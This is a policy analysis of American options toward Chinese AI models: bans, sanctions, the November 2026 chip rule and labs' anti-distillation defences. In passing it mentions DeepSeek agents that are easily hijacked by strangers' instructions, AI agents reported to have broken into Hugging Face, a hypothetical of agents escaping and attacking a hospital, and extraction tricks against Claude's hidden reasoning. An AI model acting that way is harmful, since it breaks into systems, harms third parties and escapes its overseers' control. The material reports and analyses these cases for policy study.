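Minerals give China far more leverage. China introduced controls on some rare earths in April 2025, and a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May. On 29 September the United States issued the affiliates rule, which covers subsidiaries of listed companies. China announced much wider controls ten days later, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented them as partly a response to the American rule.

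The October controls also covered lithium batteries and superhard materials, and some applied outside China. Geopolitechs explains that a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain products containing Chinese rare earths from one foreign country to another. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, prepared for disruption. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warns that a return of the controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. That is the worst case, since manufacturers hold some stocks and Beijing can grant licences selectively. But the Ford closure followed the April controls, which were much narrower.

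If China cuts mineral supplies again, it will give foreign governments another reason to subsidise mines and refineries outside China, and China's leverage will shrink as those open. They take years to build, however, so the United States can't count on them in a dispute over AI models in 2027.

### How the trade truce has shaped American decisions

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025. China suspended the October mineral controls, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule. On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China extended its side of the truce on 9 November, the day before the original deadline. The American rule and the Chinese controls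 could therefore return at about the same time.

The clearest sign that the truce has affected AI policy is the delay in blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, TechRadar's summary of a Reuters report, says that the White House held off before Trump's visit to China. The report relies on unnamed sources, but DeepSeek was still not on the list months later, which supports it.

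Diplomacy may also have affected the timing of the DeepSeek order. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the notice appeared almost three months after the order. Xi had visited Washington on 24 September, before the notice appeared. These dates are consistent with a diplomatic motive, but slow paperwork could also explain the delay.

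The truce has not stopped all US action on Chinese AI. The NSA and its partners accused six Chinese developers of distillation about two weeks before Xi's visit, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to chips in November. The administration seems to have been most reluctant to penalize many companies shortly before a summit.

This reluctance weakens the threat of sanctions. If Moonshot believes that a listing depends on the date of the next summit, it has little reason to change how it trains its models. The administration could reply that it can hold back an approved listing in exchange for soybean purchases or rare earth exports. That may be good bargaining, but a lab can't avoid a penalty by behaving well if the decision depends on trade negotiations.

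### China's own limits on its models

The Chinese government also worries about Chinese models going abroad. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a wider revision that also covers solar power and biotechnology. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data and require a licence to export a larger group of technologies.

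The Chinese magazine article by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds for that larger group. A model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of several tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, passes the second test, as do Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but qualifies because of its rank.

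The draft controls would not cover most of these models, because they exempt technology that is already public. DoorDash and Airbnb could keep the weights they have. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0's weights, which Baidu hasn't published. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls don't apply to access through APIs, websites or apps.

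It is less clear what would happen to the next Kimi model, whose weights Moonshot has not yet published. The ministry promises simplified licensing for "open-source technology exports", which suggests that at least some releases would need a licence. If so, Beijing could block an open-weight release in advance, whereas it now learns about such releases afterwards. The consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters must already register some transfers while the ministry prepares the final rules.

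Chinese officials had discussed tougher limits with Alibaba, ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) and Zhipu in the summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign users as retaliation. But Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, told Reuters that the bar for ending open-weight releases of frontier models was high, according to CTV News. Chinese developers owe much of their foreign following to those releases, so Beijing would lose influence abroad by ending them.

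### What would an American ban add?

Trivium China, a research firm, describes Washington and Beijing as "squeezing from opposite ends of the pipeline". If Beijing stopped new releases, an American ban on Chinese model weights would mostly remove older models. American companies would have to pay to replace them, and the benefit of the ban would shrink each month as better models appeared and the older ones lost their value.

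However, the two governments would restrict different things. China's draft could restrict new weights but leaves APIs and apps alone, although using a model through an API puts Americans' privacy at greater risk than running its weights. An American rule limited to services run by Chinese companies would still add protection, even if Beijing blocked all new releases of weights.

A ban would also deprive Beijing of one threat, since it couldn't punish Americans by withholding models they are already barred from using. That is an advantage, but companies would lose access to the models immediately to guard against a cutoff that may never happen. They could get much of the same protection by keeping a tested replacement ready.

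### Countries that would keep using the models

Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a Qwen-based model in June 2026, two days after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its best models worldwide. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day before Rio published its model. Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

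Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the American order. The models themselves can't have been developed in response, because training one takes longer than two days, but the order may well have affected their timing and marketing. Their broader point is stronger, because a hospital in São Paulo that lost Claude overnight has good reason to want model weights it can keep, and the strongest ones available are Chinese.

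Under an American ban, that hospital could keep using Qwen, though it might lose some American software built on it. Foreign startups would also keep their cheaper models, while their American competitors would pay more. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who say that a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies. State media have an interest in saying so, but a ban would indeed raise costs for American startups, which may give Beijing less reason to retaliate.

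U.S. allies have been willing to restrict Chinese apps. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, South Korea suspended new downloads for more than two months, and Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems. None of them stopped private companies from running DeepSeek's weights. A joint rule on Chinese apps and APIs therefore looks achievable among at least some allies, but a joint ban on weights would need agreement from governments that have shown little interest in one.

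American pressure helped change Britain's policy on Huawei. Britain decided in January 2020 to allow the company a limited role in its 5G network, then reversed the decision in July after American sanctions cut off part of Huawei's chip supply and made its equipment harder to vouch for. The United States has no similar leverage over model weights that a British company has already downloaded.

Joint testing is much easier, and Britain and the United States already do it. Their July test of Kimi K3 gave both governments the same evidence without requiring either to restrict anything. They could extend the testing to hijacking and insecure code, which matter equally to banks in London and New York, and invite countries such as Japan and South Korea to join.

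China is competing with the United States for the same countries. Barbara Li, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, began work in July. A government that has built its national model on Qwen may find it easier to join the organization than to help Washington restrict Chinese model weights.

### The risk to talks on AI safety

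In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel could be useful if an American lab's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, because Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

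In July, analysts feared that sanctions would end the dialogue before it began. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that retaliation could "scuttle" both the dialogue and the September summit, depending on how many companies Washington sanctioned and how severely. Washington did not impose such sanctions, and both went ahead. After the October measures, the Chinese ministry asked to use the dialogue more. Narrow measures have not ended the dialogue so far, but sanctions on a major developer would put it at greater risk.

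A breakdown in the dialogue would also hurt Amodei's proposal for worldwide safety tests, which needs Beijing's consent. CTV News notes that China's pre-release reviews don't cover changes people make afterwards, and neither government can control those changes alone. But the dialogue is only a few months old and isn't publicly known to have prevented an accident. If Washington gave up every penalty to protect it, Beijing could use the threat of walking out as leverage whenever it liked.

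### A ban compared with a sanction on one company

| American action | Chinese companies affected | China's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | All majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms | Wide mineral controls within ten days |
| Several trade restrictions, up to August 2026 | Companies and products in several industries | Seven American entities barred, drone controls tightened |
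| DeepSeek order and the sanctions linked to Ding, October 2026 | Six | A protest and a promise of unnamed measures |

In the three cases, China responded more strongly when more business was at stake. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Beijing was also reacting to other disputes at the time, but the pattern fits Triolo's view that the number of companies and the severity of the penalty both affect China's response.

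A ban on Chinese models would affect every Chinese developer, and Beijing would probably treat it as an attack on the whole industry. But the developers would lose less revenue than the ban's breadth suggests, because many Americans use their weights without paying. The affiliates rule threatened Chinese companies' supplies of foreign technology, which would have been much harder to replace than a few American API customers. Beijing might therefore respond to a ban with blacklisting like August's and save restrictions on minerals for a larger dispute, though nobody outside the Chinese government can be confident of that.

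A sanction on one company could provoke Beijing more than a mild rule on all Chinese AI companies. Blocking Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would do far more damage than barring every Chinese model from federal computers. StepFun is small enough that Beijing might only protest. The response to a sanction on DeepSeek is harder to predict because the company is a source of national pride in China. The White House's hesitation is a poor guide to that response, since the listing it delayed would also have hit many other firms. Nobody has yet seen how Beijing would respond to a listing of DeepSeek alone.

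## Is it better to target specific bad actors than Chinese models as a class?

Targeting specific bad actors works best against fraud and smuggling, because it penalises the people responsible and leaves most American users alone. It works poorly against the risk of Beijing giving a developer secret orders, since every Chinese developer has to obey, whatever its record. It also does little to stop a hacker who already has a model's weights, though a ban does no better.

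### Three kinds of bad actor

Policymakers in Washington talk most about targeting developers that break the rules. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other accused labs want chips, cloud computing, customers and investors, so officials can pressure them in several ways. Adding a developer to the Entity List cuts off American exports to it, blocking sanctions cut off payments, and a decision like the one against Kaspersky could close its API to Americans.

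Middlemen supply these developers with what American companies won't sell them. Some resell access to Claude through networks of false accounts, while others smuggle chips into China or run them abroad for Chinese customers. The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese actors obtain restricted chips through smuggling networks and get around export controls by using the cloud. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The New York Times reported that another firm, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such arrangements were not necessarily illegal at the time.

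Different penalties suit different middlemen. An Entity List entry hurts a chip broker, who needs goods. Blocking sanctions would probably hurt an account reseller more than an Entity List entry would, because they interfere with payments and a reseller needs little more than email addresses and a way to pay.

People who misuse published models are the hardest to reach with trade measures. The hacker's attack on the South Korean banks was already a crime under ordinary law, and the police's problem was identifying the hacker. Sanctions on a model's developer don't stop such a person from using weights they have already downloaded.

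A ban on using Chinese models would apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which belong to none of these groups. Its supporters would answer that they want to protect those companies. That is a fair answer for risks to users, such as hijacked agents, but it doesn't explain how a ban would stop fraud, smuggling or bank robbery.

### The argument for "conduct, not code"

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that regulators and prosecutors should "focus on conduct, not code". He would enforce the rules against credential fraud, prosecute trade-secret theft where the law allows it, and keep advanced chips from companies that are barred from having them. The government could also refuse to buy particular products without stopping private companies from running published weights. He is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so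 he has an interest in keeping models available, but many people without that interest make the same argument.

The large companies' July letter takes a similar position on distillation, asking for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The administration seemed to be moving in the same direction that month, when it defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot. Axios thought this distinction could become the basis for acting against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the models that American businesses use.

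The full case has five premises:

1. The worst harms come from conduct that someone can identify.
2. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to that conduct.
3. Penalties change what companies do.
4. Targeting costs American users less than a ban.
5. Evidence can justify a penalty, and the government can lift it when the conduct changes.

Schnapper-Casteras supports targeting bad actors by noting that Washington also considered prohibiting strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, in each case treating the technology as the threat because some people misused it. It banned neither outright. The comparison is useful against a general ban on open weights, but it is weaker for Chinese models because no foreign government could give orders to everyone who wrote encryption software.

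### Do the worst harms come from identifiable conduct?

Many of the harms come from specific actors. Opening the false accounts, shipping the chips and breaking into the banks were separate acts, and an investigator can in principle trace each one to a person or company.

But American users can be harmed even when nobody has misbehaved. CAISI found DeepSeek's agents easy to hijack. This is a product flaw, and DeepSeek broke no American law by publishing a model that follows strangers' instructions. A government that only punished misconduct would not warn a company about to connect such an agent to its email. It would also need product tests, which should cover American models.

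Punishing the developer also can't withdraw a model it has already released. If the Treasury blocked Zhipu, criminals would keep their copies of GLM-5.3. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supports sanctions to deter future extraction but acknowledges that "open model weights cannot be unreleased".

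Deterrence might still affect what the next model can do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If so, fewer successful extraction campaigns could mean a less dangerous GLM in a year. The effect might be modest, since Fedasiuk himself thinks stopping distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, and he credits DeepSeek's own work on reinforcement learning for most of R1's efficiency.

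### Is country of origin a poor guide?

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it behaves. Among Chinese models, GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, while earlier DeepSeek models often gave in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, an American company.

A developer's nationality is a much better guide to distillation, which weakens the case for targeting specific bad actors. The September advisory accuses all five of the leading Chinese developers, plus StepFun, of extracting American models' answers, so an official who guessed that a prominent Chinese lab had been accused would usually be right. Part of the reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell to China, so a Chinese lab can hardly use their models without getting round a restriction. But an accusation against six companies doesn't establish anything about Baidu, which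 the advisory doesn't name, or about a university group in Beijing that publishes its own model.

The more serious objection to targeting specific bad actors is that a developer's conduct is irrelevant, because Chinese law binds innocent and guilty developers alike. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, notes in Just Security that the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products on similar grounds.

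This objection holds for apps and APIs because the developer still controls them, so DeepSeek's conduct is the wrong test for whether to restrict its app. The objection mostly fails for model weights already on an American server. An order from Beijing could still affect the next release, which is a reason to test new versions before adopting them.

Schnapper-Casteras also appeals to technology neutrality, the principle that federal law should treat different kinds of technology evenly. This principle supports his case less than he suggests, because a rule on origin treats models of the same kind differently according to who made them. American law already does this with telecoms equipment and cars. Neutrality is a better argument against rules that penalise open weights while exempting closed models.

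### Do penalties change what companies do?

Khawam makes the best case that targeted penalties would deter labs from extracting rivals' capabilities. In Just Security, he describes the present incentives as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". A lab that does this risks losing some accounts, which it can replace within hours. A serious penalty should make at least some of these campaigns not worthwhile.

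Moonshot's case in 2026 fits the first half of his argument. Anthropic publicly accused the company in February, when it had counted over 3.4 million exchanges. By September it had tied more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The totals may cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting Moonshot's accounts. Still, the accusation doesn't seem to have deterred the company, and no penalty followed.

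A penalty deters misconduct only if good behaviour makes the penalty less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that illicit distillation is worth $50 million to a lab and that a listing would cost it $200 million. Stopping is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a listing by more than 25 percentage points. If the lab expects a 40 percent chance of a listing when it carries on and 35 percent when it stops, because the decision really depends on trade talks, stopping saves it an expected $10 million but costs it $50 million, so it will carry on. A larger penalty would help, but so would a closer link between the penalty and the conduct, whose only drawback is less bargaining power in trade talks over goods such as soybeans.

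Washington's record makes that link hard to believe. By late November officials had still not acted on Bessent's July threat, and they had held back DeepSeek's listing even though it had been approved. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* mentions renewed attention to chip-smuggling cases that went unpunished. An unfulfilled threat may still make a lab more cautious while a decision is pending, but each month without a decision makes the next threat easier to ignore.

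Companies can also reorganise. Zhipu founded a new subsidiary barely five weeks after its listing, and a lab that loses one account reseller can find another. Fedasiuk expects determined labs to hide extraction behind services that pass requests to many models, or behind data-labelling firms in third countries. He would put these middlemen on the Entity List, as the Commerce Department already does with firms that reroute restricted goods. He thinks sanctions would push the labs into slower, more expensive and smaller channels. It is sensible to judge sanctions by that standard, because a lab that needs a million good examples suffers if each costs ten times as much, even if it never runs out of sellers.

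The premise is therefore plausible but unproved for AI labs. Nobody has yet penalized a lab for distillation, so how labs would respond is unknown.

### Would American users lose less?

Sanctions on specific companies would spare American users of Chinese models if the government chose the right penalty. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns Reuters, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure, a spokesperson told Reuters. If the government put Alibaba on the Entity List, Thomson Reuters's American offices could keep using the model. Under a ban, they would probably have to replace a model that the company had spent money making accurate and neutral, because of what another company may have done to Anthropic.

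This premise is weaker when the government has many targets. The accused include all the leading Chinese developers, so sanctions on each of them could amount to a ban even if no one proposed one. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* anticipates a similar possibility, describing a policy under which American authorities would approve open-weight models from Nvidia, Google or the French company Mistral while using "unproven allegations of improper distillation" to keep out Chinese ones.

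How close targeting six companies would come to a ban depends on the legal tool the government uses. Adding them to the Entity List would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen or DoorDash from using Kimi. Blocking sanctions on all six would come close to a ban, because many businesses would stop running even weights they had already downloaded while the legal status of those weights was unsettled.

The government could avoid this result by naming fewer targets and starting with the engineers and resellers who ran a campaign. Khawam's proposed general licences would also help. But someone who wants a ban and lacks the votes for one would be tempted to target every leading lab in turn. Congress could guard against that by requiring separate findings for each company.

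### Can evidence justify a penalty, and good conduct end it?

A targeted penalty requires evidence against a particular company, and most of the evidence so far comes from the companies that say they are victims. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions, thinks this raises due-process questions. He wants CAISI or a similar independent body to learn to verify distillation attacks itself and distinguish them from ordinary training on public data.

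Secrecy makes the problem worse. Fedasiuk reports that in July Bessent said officials had found the "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. Officials have not published their test, so sceptics abroad have only Bessent's word. If officials published it, other researchers could repeat it and check whether the pattern had come from fraudulent accounts or from Claude's answers scattered across the web.

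Remler warns that a ban without published evidence "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments", and the same is true of a sanction. A sanction can be more open to this criticism, because a rule on Chinese apps can rest on public Chinese statutes, while a finding about Moonshot may depend on intercepted messages that the NSA will never release. The government can show secret evidence to a judge, but that doesn't persuade Moonshot's customers.

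Some of the secrecy is unnecessary. Remler writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. He thinks CAISI could regularly evaluate Chinese models and do its other work well on $60 million a year. Technical evidence about distillation would be harder to publish, since it might teach the labs how to avoid detection. An independent examiner could report only a conclusion and a level of confidence, which would still be better than the accuser's own account.

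Targeting also assumes that a company can end the penalty by changing its conduct. In principle this is its clearest advantage, because Moonshot can stop buying false accounts but can't change Chinese law or its own nationality. In practice, removal from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a lab has stopped. For the incentive to work, a government would have to say in advance what proof it would accept, such as an outside audit of a new model's training data. No Chinese lab has offered such an audit, and Beijing might forbid it.

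### The chip rule of November 2026

The closest thing to a practical test began in autumn 2026, when the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad soon after American labs tightened their defences against distillation.

The chip rule controls the sale and transfer of hardware. Suppose a data centre in Germany orders 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The sale needs a licence if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster says the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which measures how much calculation the chips can do. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Centres that share their work over a network count as one, so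 an operator can't get around the limit by splitting a large order among linked buildings.

The limit is low for training a leading model. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ calculations, the amount of training at which China's draft controls would require an export licence. The same chips would be enough to adapt a small model or serve a fair number of customers.

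Data centres that were already providing that much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January and could change the limit. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many buyers based in the United States.

The rule applies regardless of a company's conduct. It covers a Chinese carmaker that trains driving software in Singapore, even if the carmaker has never opened a Claude account, but not a European lab that distilled Claude through false accounts. Johnson quotes the department's stated aim, which is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. That aim does not include distillation or fraud as a condition.

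The rule is therefore a broad restriction on Chinese developers, but Americans can still use Chinese models. It also closes a loophole in the Entity List, because any new subsidiary that Zhipu founds will still have a Chinese parent. A lab might try moving its headquarters abroad, which is presumably why the rule makes sellers and data centres check who owns and controls their customers. If the rule succeeds, it will somewhat weaken the case for targeting specific companies, by showing that a country-wide measure can slow Chinese labs without stopping American companies such as DoorDash from using Chinese models.

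### The labs' own defences

American labs have made their models harder to copy. Their defences depend on what an account does, so they are closer to the targeted approach than the chip rule is, although no government imposes them. In October 2026 Anthropic said early evidence suggested that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data from Claude.

Anthropic concentrated on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes an experiment that shows why. A model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A model trained with only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full text therefore lowers the distilled model's score by almost nine points, but the model is still capable.

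The company built three layers of defence:

- **Access to reasoning.** API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with some newer Claude models, which had been a way of getting the reasoning out.
- **Detection.** A two-stage classifier, a program that sorts suspicious requests from normal ones, blocks extraction attempts. It catches tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.
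- **Cost.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks.

Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them within two hours of an attack.

Targeting bad actors can also harm honest customers. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand requests, according to 许, but a company that sends a million a month could see several hundred fail and still pay for them. Anthropic warns that software that rewrites earlier turns of a conversation, for instance to shorten a long exchange, may need changes. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. A lab that needs the money more than Anthropic does might decide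 to accept such traffic.

The figure of 90 to 99 percent comes from Anthropic, which can count only the distillation it detects. If Moonshot had found a reseller whose traffic looked entirely normal, the estimate would not include the data Moonshot took that way. Independent testers could check the defences by trying to distil Claude with Anthropic's permission.

### Have these measures slowed Chinese labs?

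Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu had missed its target of releasing its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month. One of the agency's two sources partly blamed stronger defences against distillation. At the time, the lab hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the same source said the chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

The report on Moonshot is a forecast. The company usually leaves about six months between major models and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 isn't late yet. It would be due in January 2027 on the usual schedule, or around the middle of that year if Moonshot lost that computing power.

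All the information about the delays comes from unnamed insiders, as Cornelißen points out. They may be right, but they also have reasons to slant their accounts. A Chinese lab that wants the rule relaxed might understate the harm to persuade Washington that the rule doesn't work, or exaggerate it to win help from Beijing. Zhipu has shareholders in Hong Kong, which gives it a reason to blame a late product on American restrictions rather than on a failed training run.

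The chip rule can hardly have caused Zhipu to miss a release planned for November, because it took effect on the 19th of that month and gave existing data centres 90 days. The lab has also partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Defences against distillation could have contributed, since Anthropic had introduced several of them by September. The size of GLM-5.5 could also have contributed, since it has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model that Zhipu used for its stopgap, GLM-5.4. The Entity List may have been another factor, because it has limited Zhipu's access to American hardware since January 2025.

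Moonshot depends much more on the chips that the rule covers. Cornelißen, citing The Information, says that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of K3. But the company was short of computing power before the rule existed. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported in July that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Chips used to serve customers aren't available to train K4, so demand for K3 might have slowed the next model even without the rule.

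There are early signs that the rule has reduced Chinese demand for overseas chips. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The 7 percent fall could have other causes, and lower demand for chips doesn't prove that any model has been delayed.

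The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and the American labs as clamping down together, which makes the effects of their measures hard to separate. The coming year may offer a rough comparison, because both Chinese labs face the defences against distillation but Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule. If K4 is delayed much more than GLM-5.5, the chip rule will be the more likely cause. If both are delayed equally, the more likely cause will be the defences or the difficulty of building such large models.

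Moonshot's reported response is more informative than the dates. According to Constantin, the company turned to models from Google and Meta once OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy. Anthropic had warned in October that distillers would move to less protected models unless other companies built defences too. Moonshot has also tried to rent more computing power in Europe. The chip rule applies worldwide, so renting there would not by itself avoid it, but it might help if a European data centre obtained a licence or stayed under the limit.

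Moonshot's move to other models may not be as bad as it looks. Meta publishes the weights of some models, and a lab that trains on an open model's answers may need no false accounts, depending on the licence. Fedasiuk would treat that as fair competition. If the defences had pushed Moonshot from fraud to a lawful source, they would have done what a targeted policy is supposed to do, even if K4 turned out just as good. But Reuters' account doesn't establish which models Moonshot used or how it got access to them. If Moonshot used false accounts to reach Google's Gemini, the defences would only have shifted the fraud to another company.

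### The measures compared

The costs in the table are those for American companies and individuals. In the rows on sanctions, they are the costs if the target is a major developer such as Moonshot or Alibaba.

| Measure | Risks it reaches | Cost to American users | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all Chinese models | Data sent to China, model flaws and dependence, where companies comply; not misuse abroad | High, above all for products built on Chinese base models | An order is easy to revoke and a law hard to repeal; companies would already have paid to switch |
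| Rule against apps and APIs run by Chinese companies | Data sent to China; changes that a developer makes from afar | Low to moderate, since many users could move to an American host | The Commerce Department can amend it |
| Limits in government, contracts and critical infrastructure | The same risks as a ban, in the most sensitive systems | Low for most companies; higher for contractors and utilities | Fairly easy for an agency rule; slower if Congress wrote it |
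| Disclosure or an AI bill of materials | Hidden use of a model; flaws only if buyers act on the information | Low, with some risk to reputation | Easy |
| Safety tests for every model | Agent hijacking and insecure code; not secret orders to a developer | Moderate: fees, delays and some lost models | Easy, because a corrected model can pass |
| Entity List entry for a developer | Its supply of American chips and technology | Very low | Hard: removal takes a unanimous vote |
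| Blocking sanctions on a developer | Its revenue, its API and its American cloud services | High, with doubt over downloaded weights | The Treasury can lift them, though banks may stay away |
| Commerce Department decision against one developer | Data sent to that developer; hosting of its models if covered | Moderate | The department can withdraw it |
| Penalties on account resellers and chip brokers | Fraudulent access and smuggling | Almost none | Easy |
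| Prosecution of people who misuse models | Hacking and other crimes, once police identify the person | None | Prosecutors can drop charges; a conviction is harder to undo |
| November 2026 chip rule | Training by any Chinese company on American chips abroad | None at first; perhaps fewer cheap new models later | The department can amend it or grant licences, but labs can't recover lost time |
| American labs' defences | Distillation of the models they protect | Low: some blocked requests and software changes | Very easy, since each lab controls its own |
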